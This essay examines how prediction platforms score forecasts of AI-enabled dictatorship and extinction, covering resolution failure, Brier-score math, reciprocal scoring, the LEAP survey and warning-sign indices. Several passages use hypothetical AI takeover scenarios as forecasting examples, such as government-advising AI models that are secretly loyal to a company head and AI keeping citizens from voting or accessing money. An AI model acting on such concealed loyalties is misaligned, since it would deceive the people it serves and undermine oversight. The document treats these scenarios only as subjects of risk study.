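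The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* fits this pattern. Its 44 forecasters had a median of 1% but a mean of 19.1%, and the mean is close to the 16.5% to 18.1% for Paperclipalypse. If Metaculus scales up its medians in this way, the 25% for AI-Dystopia is inflated compared with its yes-or-no forecasts, including the 6% for a world government. A yes-or-no question on AI-Dystopia with the same text and deadline would show how much it is inflated.

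## When the outcome would stop the question from being resolved

A platform can score a forecast of tyranny only if someone is free to notice the tyranny and apply the rules. Several of the forecast outcomes could remove or intimidate that person, or leave no evidence for them to see. In other cases the question would resolve correctly, but forecasters who were right would gain little from it.

| What goes wrong | Example | Likely result |
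|---|---|---|
| Nobody is left | AI kills everyone | The question never resolves |
| The platform closes or changes hands | A new regime shuts Metaculus down or picks its administrators | No resolution, annulment or a false No |
| The index stops or becomes unreliable | A regime closes Freedom House, or pressures EIU into a better rating | A switch to another source, annulment or a false No |
| The seizure of power stays secret | The AI models that advise a government are secretly loyal to a company head | A false No |
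| The winner can't use the payout | A regime freezes the winner's account | A correct Yes with little or no reward |

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to resolve the question, so it couldn't be resolved wrongly. Under a dictatorship, the administrators, the index's staff and the forecasters would still be alive, and the ruler might want to influence them. The question could then resolve No while the dictatorship was in power, and forecasters who had correctly predicted it would lose points.

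How much a ruler would care about a question's resolution depends on its wording. Someone who governed 80% of humanity would probably boast about it, so Metaculus' question on a world government might resolve correctly even under that government. The same ruler would object to the labels "Not Free" and "AI-Dystopia". North Korea has "Democratic" in its official name, while China's constitution states that the Communist Party leads the country. Questions whose criteria describe institutions without condemning them should therefore be more likely to resolve correctly when a ruler controls whoever resolves them.

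Even an accidental delay at an official source can make a market resolve incorrectly, and a regime that wanted a particular answer could interfere far more. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter piece from an investor in the industry, describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but a government website did not show the change until the next day, and traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. In another market, people bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. Several news outlets described his outfit as a suit, but the holders of a cryptocurrency token disputed the answer and it changed from Yes to No.

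### How far the best forecast falls

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p. If the event happens, the question has probability q of correctly resolving Yes, and if it doesn't, the question always resolves No. The forecaster reports a probability r, chosen to minimize the expected Brier penalty.

Suppose first that the platform annuls the question whenever resolution fails. The event happens and the question resolves Yes with probability pq. The event happens and the platform annuls the question with probability p(1 − q), in which case r makes no difference. The event doesn't happen with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is

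pq(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Raising r slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 2pq(1 − r) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − p)r. The penalty is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

r = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

This is the probability of the event given that the question is resolved. Every proper scoring rule leads to the same formula, because the forecaster is in effect forecasting only the cases that get scored.

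If failures resolve No instead, the forecaster is scored in every case, and the chance of a Yes is simply pq. The best forecast is then

r = pq

A forecaster might believe there is a 10% chance of dictatorship and a 20% chance that a dictatorship would lead to a correct Yes. The best forecast is then about 2.2% (0.02/0.92) if a dictatorship would otherwise lead to annulment, and 2% if it would otherwise lead to a false No.

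| Belief (p) | Chance of a correct Yes (q) | Best forecast if failures are annulled | Best forecast if failures resolve No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 64.3% | 18% |

The way the question fails matters little for unlikely events but a lot for likely ones, because a false No keeps the best forecast at or below q, however certain the forecaster is that the event will happen. For example, someone who was sure that a dictatorship was coming, and thought it had an 80% chance of controlling the resolver and causing a false No, would score best by forecasting 20%.

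*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) cites a result by the statistician Dennis Lindley that a proper scoring rule generally stops being proper if the score counts for more in one outcome than in another. This applies to annulment, since annulling some of the disasters gives the Yes outcome a weight of q and the No outcome a weight of one.

The formulas can be run backwards to infer what forecasters believe only if every forecaster cares solely about the score and has the same q in mind. Under those assumptions, the 6% forecast for a world government would correspond to a belief of 11% or 12% if q were 50%, and 24% or 30% if q were 20%, depending on the formula. Nobody has measured q for any of these questions, so readers can use the formulas to see how far off a published number could be, but not to correct it.

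### When the payout loses its value

A market can resolve correctly and still have the wrong price. Suppose a "Yes" share costs m and pays a dollar, and that money is worth only a fraction w as much to the trader if the event happens. A Yes brings a gain of 1 − m that feels like w(1 − m), and a No costs m. The trader breaks even when pw(1 − m) equals (1 − p)m, or

m = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

This is the annulment formula with w in place of q. A trader who believes the chance is 10% and expects the payout to be worth a fifth as much under a dictatorship would pay at most 2.2 cents. If that trader also thought only a fifth of dictatorships would lead to a correct Yes, the two effects would multiply, and the most they would pay would fall to about 0.4 cents.

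In a comment under the forum post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an Australian reader described being tempted to bet on nuclear war because they expected Australia's government to outlast most others. The reader hesitated because most markets pay out in US dollars, which might be worth little after such a war.

The distortion can also go the other way. Someone who expects to flee after a coup might value a dollar in a foreign account three times as much as usual. If they believed a coup had a 10% chance, they would pay up to 25 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman whose payment depends on her forecast and on whether her paralysed husband recovers. The same sum could be worth more to her in one case than in the other, and economists cannot tell from ordinary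 choices whether it is. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) suggests having the forecaster also choose between two lotteries, which shows whether their stake in the event pushes the reported belief up or down. The platforms don't include this choice, so a high price on dictatorship could come from fear or from people buying insurance.

Extinction can also distort forecasts of tyranny, even when the tyranny itself would not stop the question from being resolved. The forum post shows that if extinction cancels all bets, a trader should price any other event at its probability given that humanity survives. Suppose a world government has a 6% chance of forming by 2100, and humanity has a 20% chance of dying out by then, but only a 5% chance if a world government forms, because it would end arms races. The price should then be 6% × 0.95/0.80, or about 7.1%. A trader who thought a world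 government made extinction more likely would price it below 6%.

### What forecasters do with a question that can't resolve Yes

The clearest test is Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) on Metaculus, because q is practically zero. Someone who cared only about points would enter the site's minimum of 0.1% whatever they believed. The community prediction was 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, and 1% in 2026, with 168.

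A forecast of 1% is still ten times the minimum, so the typical forecaster was not simply trying to maximize points. In October 2024, the median of 70 forecasters was also 1%, but Metaculus gave their mean as 13.2%. That would happen if, for example, 56 people answered 1% and the other 14 averaged 62%. Those 14 would have given up points if humanity survived, with no chance of earning any if it didn't.

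This doesn't prove that forecasters believe the 1% figure, because someone who believed 5% could also enter 1% by shading the answer towards safety. Such shading might show up in a comparison between forecasts of extinction and forecasts of disasters that leave survivors to score them. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post that collects Metaculus and Manifold forecasts, has figures for this comparison. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would then kill at least 95%. Multiplied together, these give a 6.6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95% of humanity. The post also lists a 2% forecast that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people.

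Some of that drop must reflect what forecasters really believe, since killing the last few hundred million people is harder than killing the first few billion. Different people also answered each question. In October 2024, 28 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) gave a 3% chance to a population below 5 billion. That is again somewhat higher than the figure for extinction, and either explanation could account for the difference.

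The gap between another pair of forecasts in the forum post is harder to explain by incentives. Metaculus forecasters put existential risk at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, but put extinction within five years of general AI's arrival at 7%. Most outcomes covered by either question would leave nobody to resolve it, so forecasters who wanted points should have moved both forecasts towards the minimum. The gap probably comes from the different periods, the broader meaning of "existential" and the different people who answered.

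Two Manifold markets on whether AI will cause human extinction before 2030 provide something close to a natural experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers this outcome very likely, created one that cancels in 2027, so that traders can profit from changes in its price while they are still alive. It stood at 13% when the other, an ordinary market, stood at 5%. Traders who put the probability at 13% would pay only 5 cents for a share in the ordinary market if they valued its payout at about a third of face value. But the post also suggests that Yudkowsky's market attracts people who share his views, which could produce the same gap. Even 5% is too high for a share that can never pay its owner, so some traders must be buying to express an opinion or to resell.

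### What forecasters say they are doing

Some commenters do think about q. Under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, argued that AI would kill everyone in most such cases, leaving only the "not very likely-seeming" case in which it killed half a billion people and Manifold could still pay out. The market was at 5% with seven traders. The commenter was describing the annulment formula in words, by estimating the chance of the event among the cases where the market still worked.

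On Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, the creator couldn't promise that the market would resolve Yes if everyone died. One way it could pay out, the creator wrote, is if every human became a digital copy, since biological humanity would be extinct and the copies could collect their winnings. They also warned that the market's incentives, normally its main strength, become a weakness when the question is about extinction.

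The best evidence about an index captured by a dictatorship comes from the Manifold market on whether most Western democracies will stop being democratic. One trader who expected a No said they were "partly betting" that EIU's index, "if published in a fascist state", would call that state democratic. The trader then gave, "more seriously", a long historical argument that fascism wouldn't return, so a captured index was at most a secondary reason. Another commenter also expected dictatorships to compromise the index but still thought the market was priced too low. A third asked how the market would resolve if there were no humans left in 2034. These comments show that traders notice the problem, but not how much it affects the price.

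Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a Manifold market on q itself: "If AI wipes out humanity, will it resolve applicable markets correctly?" If the AI ignored Manifold, the right answer would be No, but nobody would be there to enter it. The market would be resolved honestly mainly in cases where the AI did resolve markets, and the answer would then usually be Yes. The missing resolver therefore pushes the price up, because a trader who cared only about the payout, and could collect it after human extinction, should pay close to full price for Yes even while thinking an honest AI resolver extremely unlikely.

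A commenter on a Metaculus question about human extinction by 2100 recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability, because nobody would care about the result if humanity died out, but called the advice "pseudo humorous". In a later discussion, someone estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a user would be alive in 2100, Metaculus would still exist and the user would still care about the points. Gaming a question that far away therefore brings almost no reward. But the question on extinction after AGI closes in 2036, when many of its forecasters will probably still be using the site.

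### Reasons to answer honestly anyway

Many people forecast because they enjoy being accurate, want a good reputation, or hope the numbers will be useful. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* makes this argument about extinction, where accurate information might help prevent the disaster. A forecaster who hopes to influence governments has no reason to enter a misleadingly low 0.1%, but might enter a higher probability than they believe to raise the alarm.

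Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, write that the communities on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open frown on people who pursue accuracy at other forecasters' expense. But they also quote a forecaster in the top 1% on a third site, who was answering a question about antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring "a lot of points", whereas a No would probably take five years to resolve, by which time the forecaster wouldn't care.

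That comment is about waiting for a resolution, not about having no one to resolve the question, but it shows that some skilled forecasters forecast to earn points. Hoga and Lehmann looked for the same behaviour in Metaculus' records. They compared 775 questions that resolve on a fixed date with 798 that can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end, and followed 202 people who had often answered both kinds. For events that happened 30% of the time, their model estimates an average forecast of 32.9% on the fixed-date questions and 36.4% on the others. They conclude that forecasters shift their forecasts towards the outcome that would reward them sooner.

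If Hoga and Lehmann are right that reputation alone distorts forecasts on Metaculus, blocked resolution should distort them too. But forecasters who honestly overestimate how often sudden changes happen would produce the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a few questions about whether something will *not* happen, and they doubt that a mental bias would depend on the wording. But overestimating change would also make those forecasts too low, so their reply doesn't rule out this explanation.

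The distortion found in the study would also raise forecasts of coups and dictatorships, because those questions can resolve Yes early. The risk that whoever seizes power would control the question's resolver would lower them. The two effects might partly cancel out. The study's median time between forecast and resolution was 118 days, so it provides little evidence about which effect would be larger on a question that runs to 2100.

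Hoga and Lehmann also cite research showing that people like to be honest and to be seen as honest, and they suspect that forecasters compromise between honesty and their score. This fits the extinction question, where the median is low but well above the minimum. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people can rise to the top by following a bad incentive without meaning to. As long as no catastrophe has happened, the people who gave it the lowest probabilities have the best scores, as they also would if those probabilities were correct. Newcomers may then learn from them.

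Sincere answers would solve only part of the problem. A commenter under Kendiukhov's post described many of the extinction markets as "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play money). People can answer a poll honestly, but nobody gets a reward for finding and correcting its mistakes, and that reward is the usual reason for trusting a market over a survey. A platform could measure the distortion by randomly assigning forecasters to two versions of a question on tyranny, one scored normally and one that paid everyone a flat fee.

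### What the resolution criteria can fix

A fallback source helps if an index closes, but may not help if the index starts publishing false ratings. The Manifold market on Western democracies switches to another source if EIU's index "ceases to exist or significantly changes its methodology". A regime that pressured the analysts without changing the published methodology would trigger neither condition. Better criteria would name several indices in advance and specify how the question resolves if they disagree.

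Suppose three indices each have an independent 80% chance of reporting a dictatorship honestly. A majority of them would then be right 90% of the time. If each had only a 20% chance, a majority would be right about 10% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single index. Accepting a report from any one of the three would raise the chance of a correct resolution from 20% to 49%, but one mistaken index could then produce a false Yes. Metaculus' question on an American dictatorship partly uses this rule, because a rating from either Freedom House or EIU meets one of its criteria.

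The independence assumption is reasonable only if the indices are in different countries. An American regime could put pressure on Freedom House in Washington more easily than on EIU in London or V-Dem in Gothenburg. But Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket are all American companies, so even if V-Dem's index stayed accurate, an American platform would still have to use it to resolve the question. A trustee abroad could hold any prize money and a copy of the rules and forecasts, and resolve the question if the platform couldn't.

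Some Manifold users have written rules for who resolves a question if its creator can't, mostly with ordinary misfortunes in mind. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* is annulled if humanity is extinct, and the Manifold team resolves it after a collapse. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* promised to poll experts in 2100, and someone asked what would happen if the creator was dead by then. The reply was that whoever was in charge would decide. That works well enough for a death, but on a question about dictatorship, the person in charge could be the dictator's appointee.

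A stricter rule would resolve the question Yes whenever the resolver stopped responding, but platforms also close when they run out of money. If dictatorship has a 10% chance of happening by 2100, and the platform has a 30% chance of closing for ordinary reasons if it doesn't, the question would wrongly resolve Yes at least 27% of the time. To avoid this, the trustee would need evidence that the state had caused the resolver to stop responding.

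Early triggers avoid some of these problems by settling the question before anyone can interfere. Manifold's question on EIU downgrading the United States counts any edition before 2030, so a downgrade in 2027 would count even if the index closed in 2028, whereas a question about the country's score in 2040 needs EIU to be still operating and honest in 2040. The market on Western democracies has an early trigger for conquest. If border changes put most of the listed countries under undemocratic rule according to the latest ratings, it resolves Yes without waiting for the next edition.

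Early triggers encourage the distortion that Hoga and Lehmann describe. Their preferred remedy is to ask whether something will have happened by a set date and to reward nobody until then, but that delay would give a new regime time to interfere with the resolver. A platform could record the answer immediately and award the points on the set date, but forecasters would have to trust the platform to still be independent by then.

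Conditioning on an earlier event can also make part of a forecast checkable. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* puts the chance of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people at 34% if AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, and at 8% if it doesn't. The market has only two traders, so these numbers mean little. But people could check in 2030 whether AI had kept citizens from voting or from accessing their money, and properly score that part of the forecast. There would still be no reliable way to resolve whether near-extinction followed.

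A secret seizure of power is harder to handle, because no trigger works until somebody discovers it. Allowing more time for evidence to emerge would raise q, but it would also delay the score, and the question would still wrongly resolve No if the ruler stayed hidden throughout. A worldwide dictatorship may leave no foreign index or trustee to resolve the question, and extinction would leave nobody to resolve it, however it was worded. In those cases platforms can only ask about earlier events or use scoring methods that don't need an outcome.

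## Ways to score a forecast without waiting for the outcome

The nearest substitute for an outcome is another group's forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. The organiser can pay everyone within weeks, even on a question about 2100, so payment doesn't depend on who will control the judging of the outcome by then.

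### Predicting what another panel will say

Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* why reciprocal scoring might produce accurate forecasts even though it doesn't reward anyone for being right. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could agree on a number that isn't their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling and expects careful modelling to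 lead to the same number. On dictatorship or world government, forecasters who didn't want to do that work could all enter the number Metaculus already publishes.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In the first, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers offered one group prizes for matching the real outcomes, a second (the reciprocal group) prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third prizes awarded by lottery. On a standardized error scale where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

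This result is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so participants were predicting the answers of people who had a reason to forecast the end of the month accurately. Neither panel would have that reason on a question about worldwide dictatorship.

The second study is a closer match. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths, first with no change in policy and then under 13 hypothetical policies such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to the stay-at-home order, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

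The forecasters were much further off on the number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who correctly expected the higher toll would have earned less by reporting it than by matching the other team's forecast, which was too low.

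The model in the paper helps explain why. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and the best report is a weighted average:

report = (α × own belief + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

The model assumes that people's information is wrong only at random, in different directions, so a forecaster's own belief is also their best guess of what the others will say. A shared error breaks that assumption. Someone who believes a coup has a 10% chance, expects the other panel to say 2%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth would report 3.6%. A larger prize would push the report closer to 2%. In a survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only 15% on average.

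Secret information is a particular problem for questions about power. An engineer who has learned that a company's AI models are secretly loyal to its head would score best by ignoring this, because the other team doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams therefore help with information like an untranslated news article, but if each person has a 0.1% chance of learning about the secret loyalty, the whole team will miss it 95% of the time.

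The result also depends on whom the organiser puts on the panel. When McCaslin and colleagues asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a group of experts worried about AI gave an average of 16.8% and a group of sceptical superforecasters gave 0.25%. A forecast that scored very well against one group would score badly against the other.

A clear advantage of reciprocal scoring for these questions is that it can score forecasts about policies that no government will adopt. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same, to avoid the hidden common causes that distort ordinary conditional forecasts. Researchers could ask in the same way how much compulsory audits of AI models for secret loyalties would reduce the risk of a coup. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock,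 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for extreme risks and would also score people on how well they predict which explanations others will find insightful.

### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a related method when it asked its members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid progress" best described AI's advance. Murphy, the report's lead author, defended the design as a way to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, and cited reciprocal scoring as similar work. The report presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

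The forum user titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the LEAP report confused: whether progress will be rapid, whether the panel as a whole will call it rapid, and what share of the panel will call it rapid. The panel answered the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the result as an answer to the first.

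In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their probability that the panel says "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If the 90% and 20% are instead the shares of the panel that would say "rapid", the forecaster's best answer to the third question is still about 36% under squared-error scoring, which LEAP uses. Under a rule that penalises the absolute distance from the result, the best answer would be 20%.

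The same calculation also works in reverse. If a forecaster with this view of the panel answers 23% to the third question, they believe rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The rapid scenario would then add about one percentage point, instead of six, to the overall risk of four or more authoritarian great powers.

Nobody can correct the published figure this way, because nobody knows which question each person answered. The survey item was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

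The institute argued that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, also defended asking panellists to predict their peers' answers. Even if a stubborn panellist will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, Karger would like to know what that person expects the others to say. But titotal points out that an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal would ask for the plain probability, unscored, and ask about the panel separately.

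### An index of warning signs

Forecasters can also be scored on events that would come before a dictatorship, while people are still free to check the results. The U.S. Democracy Threat Index does this with 39 indicators chosen by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. Each indicator is a question about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period, and the index is the unweighted average of the 39 probabilities (Metaculus, 2025). The same questions cover 2025–26 and 2027–28, and Metaculus filled in the results for 2021 to 2024 afterwards.

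The indicators vary greatly in seriousness. Bright Line Watch lists questions on whether a losing presidential candidate will refuse to concede, whether the government will send a current or former citizen to a foreign prison, and whether officials will tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. According to its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), forecasters in August 2026 gave a 95% chance that at least ten people affiliated with the president will receive pardons or commutations in 2027–28, and an 85% chance that the government will formally investigate at least five top universities.

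An average of such numbers is not the probability of a dictatorship. The example below uses invented forecasts for two countries and four indicators.

| Indicator | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The president pardons ten allies | 95% | 50% |
| The government investigates five universities | 85% | 50% |
| Officials tell police to ignore a court order | 10% | 50% |
| The president suspends the right to challenge detention in court | 10% | 50% |
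| Average | 50% | 50% |

Both countries have an index of 50%, but the two gravest events are five times as likely in country B. The average also doesn't show whether the events would happen together. The chance of all four happening in country B is about 6% if they are independent, but could be 50% if they all depend on whether one ruthless person wins an election. Even if all four happened, the result might not be a dictatorship.

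Because the index has 39 indicators, some very bad news would barely change it. If the chance that the president suspends the right to challenge detention rose from 5% to 95%, the index would rise by only 2.3 points. In July 2026, political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch gave an average probability of 8% that by 2032 the country's leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks. Their estimate comes from a different group and covers a different period, but it is much closer to a forecast of dictatorship than the index is.

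The fall in the expected index for 2027–28, from 47% to 39%, began in mid-December 2025. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests two causes: smooth special elections in November, in which the president's preferred candidates lost, and a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James, one of the president's opponents. New or more careful forecasters could also have lowered the index without any change in the news. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) already described the index in October, but Bright Line Watch dates the official launch to 11 December, and Metaculus began counting forecasts towards its $7,500 accuracy prize the next day. Metaculus could test this explanation by following only the people who forecast both before and after the launch.

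Alexander's main objection is that somebody has to choose the questions. Two are about whether companies will receive favours after spending money on groups or cryptocurrencies linked to the president, and so far this use of cryptocurrency has been a Republican form of corruption. Alexander doesn't accuse Bright Line Watch of bias but sees no way to prove that it searched equally hard for Democratic forms. A commenter under Metaculus' announcement did accuse it of bias, calling the group left-wing academics who had listed things they expected the current administration to do. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch had also harshly criticised the Biden administration, but promised to reconsider the label "nonpartisan".

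The objection is strongest against comparisons with earlier presidencies. People who write questions in 2025 will naturally think of the abuses of 2025, so applying the same questions to 2021 will probably turn up fewer abuses. The objection matters less for changes in a single forecast, such as the fall from 47% to 39%, because the questions stayed the same.

Alexander also asks what would happen if a hundred Democrats joined Metaculus and gave the most pessimistic answers they could. One of the questions had 86 forecasters at the time. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so 12 coordinated newcomers would hold half the total weight on that question and might control its median for a while. They would have to do the same on many questions to move the index much, and they would lose points if they were wrong. Metaculus told Alexander that it had good security, and so far nobody seems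 to care enough about the index to attack it.

Even simple events have been hard to check. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 remaining events for 2025–26 had happened. The crowd still gave a 7% chance to a senior military leader joining an election campaign, although a former vice admiral had met the criteria in January by filing to run for Congress. It also gave a 13% chance to a donor receiving a large government award, although one already had. The AI forecasting systems Preseen and FutureSearch both found the candidacy, and FutureSearch also found the award. Metaculus annulled a third question, on mergers, because its criteria misdescribed how the agencies work and depended on information that isn't public. Public filings can go unnoticed for half a year, so an indicator of secret control over AI systems would need someone assigned to look for it.

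### Trees that link early events to a distant one

A conditional tree shows how much each warning sign should change a forecaster's probability of an outcome, whereas an index gives every sign equal weight. McCaslin and colleagues built such trees for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, 24 people gave their probability of extinction, named events that would change it, and said what the new probability would be.

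The researchers measured the value of each resulting question by how much its answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a question is the expected fall in H once its answer is known, divided by the starting H. An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would also change the forecast a lot.

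A tree for the concentration of power could end with the question of whether a small group will use AI to take control of a G20 country that is now a democracy by 2050. This example has two earlier events, and its probabilities are invented. Event A is that a single company or government project has more than half of the world's AI computing power by 2030. Event B is that by 2035 a G20 government lets AI systems use force against people in its own country without human approval.

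| What happens first | Chance of this path | Chance of a takeover on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Only A | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Only B | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| Neither | 60% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.8% |

This forecaster starts at 7.8% and would move to 18% if A happened or to about 5% if it didn't. Learning about A removes 5.5% of their uncertainty on average, and learning about B removes 7.6%, so B is the better question to put on a platform. Finding a secret loyalty in a country's military AI might raise the forecast to 60%, but if that discovery has only a 0.5% chance, learning the answer removes just 1.6% of their uncertainty on average.

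A platform could score the forecasts of A and B as usual in 2030 and 2035. It could also ask the same people for a new forecast of a takeover and compare it with the one they had said they would make, a check that McCaslin and colleagues propose for their own trees. A forecaster who had said they would move to 18% but stayed at 7.8% would have to explain what else had changed. But the 30% in the first row would remain unscored, and a group that took power secretly might never trigger A or B.

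In McCaslin and colleagues' study, tree questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. That comparison is based on seven or eight superforecasters, and it measures how much they expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Many also gave inconsistent forecasts at first, which implied that an event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all.

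A single person can decide the ranking in a group that small. The question on "administrative disempowerment", in which AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money, ranked first among the questions for 2030 for both superforecasters and experts. It ranked first among the superforecasters mostly because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

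A question that counted a sharp worldwide rise in autocracy as one way to resolve Yes ranked near the bottom for both groups. The trees were about extinction, so the question could still be a good warning sign for dictatorship. Researchers who want a tree about concentrated power would have to hold new interviews, and should include experts on coups and failing democracies as well as experts on AI.

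### Forecasting later forecasts

A long-range question can also be split into a chain of shorter ones. In 2026, forecasters predict what the crowd will say in 2030 about the chance of a dictatorship by 2050. In 2030, they predict the crowd's 2034 forecast for the same question, and so on, so each prediction can be scored within a few years.

Scoring each forecast against the next one in a chain shouldn't change an honest forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives dictatorship a 10% chance. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that news by 2030 will have raised the right figure to 25%, and a three-in-four chance that it will have lowered it to 5%. The average of those later figures, weighted by their chances, is also 10%. But the platform will score the last forecast in the chain on the outcome. If there is only a 20% chance that a dictatorship would allow the question to be resolved correctly,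 forecasters who want points will report about 2% when they believe 10%. Earlier forecasters who expect this will also answer about 2%.

Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) has only one such link, since forecasters predict a future survey rating. The experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July 2026, and Metaculus forecasters expected 51 by the end of the year. The rating last fell that far when Trump returned to office and it dropped from 67 to 55. An undated reading showed only four forecasters, so the 51 may reflect old forecasts that nobody has updated more than an expected crisis. Two AI forecasting systems both expected 56.

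A chain could instead end with a resolution council, a panel that settles a question by its own judgement. The council could give a probability while it is still free to speak, and the platform would use that probability in the scoring formula in place of the outcome. Forecasters would then do best to submit the probability they expect the council to give, on average. As with reciprocal scoring, they would have a reason to copy the council's likely mistakes, but its members could be given access to evidence that the crowd lacks, such as AI developers' internal records.

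Who appoints the council matters most for questions about power. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions depends on whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident a certain kind of planning, strategically aware AI exists. If Carlsmith is unavailable, the decision will go to a panel of experts nominated by people who were researchers at Open Philanthropy in 2022. Because the rule fixes the year, whoever runs the organisation later can't choose the nominators. A question on dictatorship could use the same rule with nominators in several countries, though a worldwide regime could still put pressure on them all.

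The easiest substitute for an outcome is the market's own price, which is due to be used as a guide in resolving one of the five-worlds markets on Manifold. But any price can then become self-fulfilling. A trader who gives an AI dystopia a 25% chance gains nothing from buying at 9 cents if the market will close and pay out at 9 cents. Even with a 10% chance that the real outcome decides the payout, the share is worth only 10.6 cents to that trader.

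Market prices are a better way to resolve a forecast if the market itself will be settled by a real outcome. One indicator in the Democracy Threat Index resolves Yes if prices on Kalshi and Polymarket both imply more than a 20% chance that a major party will nominate a president who has already won two elections. Traders lose money if they are wrong about the nomination, so their prices have some connection to events. But someone who wanted the indicator to resolve Yes could try to buy enough shares to push both prices above 20%, and a brief jump might be enough unless the rules require the prices to stay there.

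## How far long-range crowd forecasts can be trusted

A market on a distant event can have the wrong price even if everyone trusts the resolver, because traders who correct the price have to wait years to be paid. Metaculus forecasters mostly avoid this problem because they stake no money. But hardly anyone in either group has a record of being right about events decades away.

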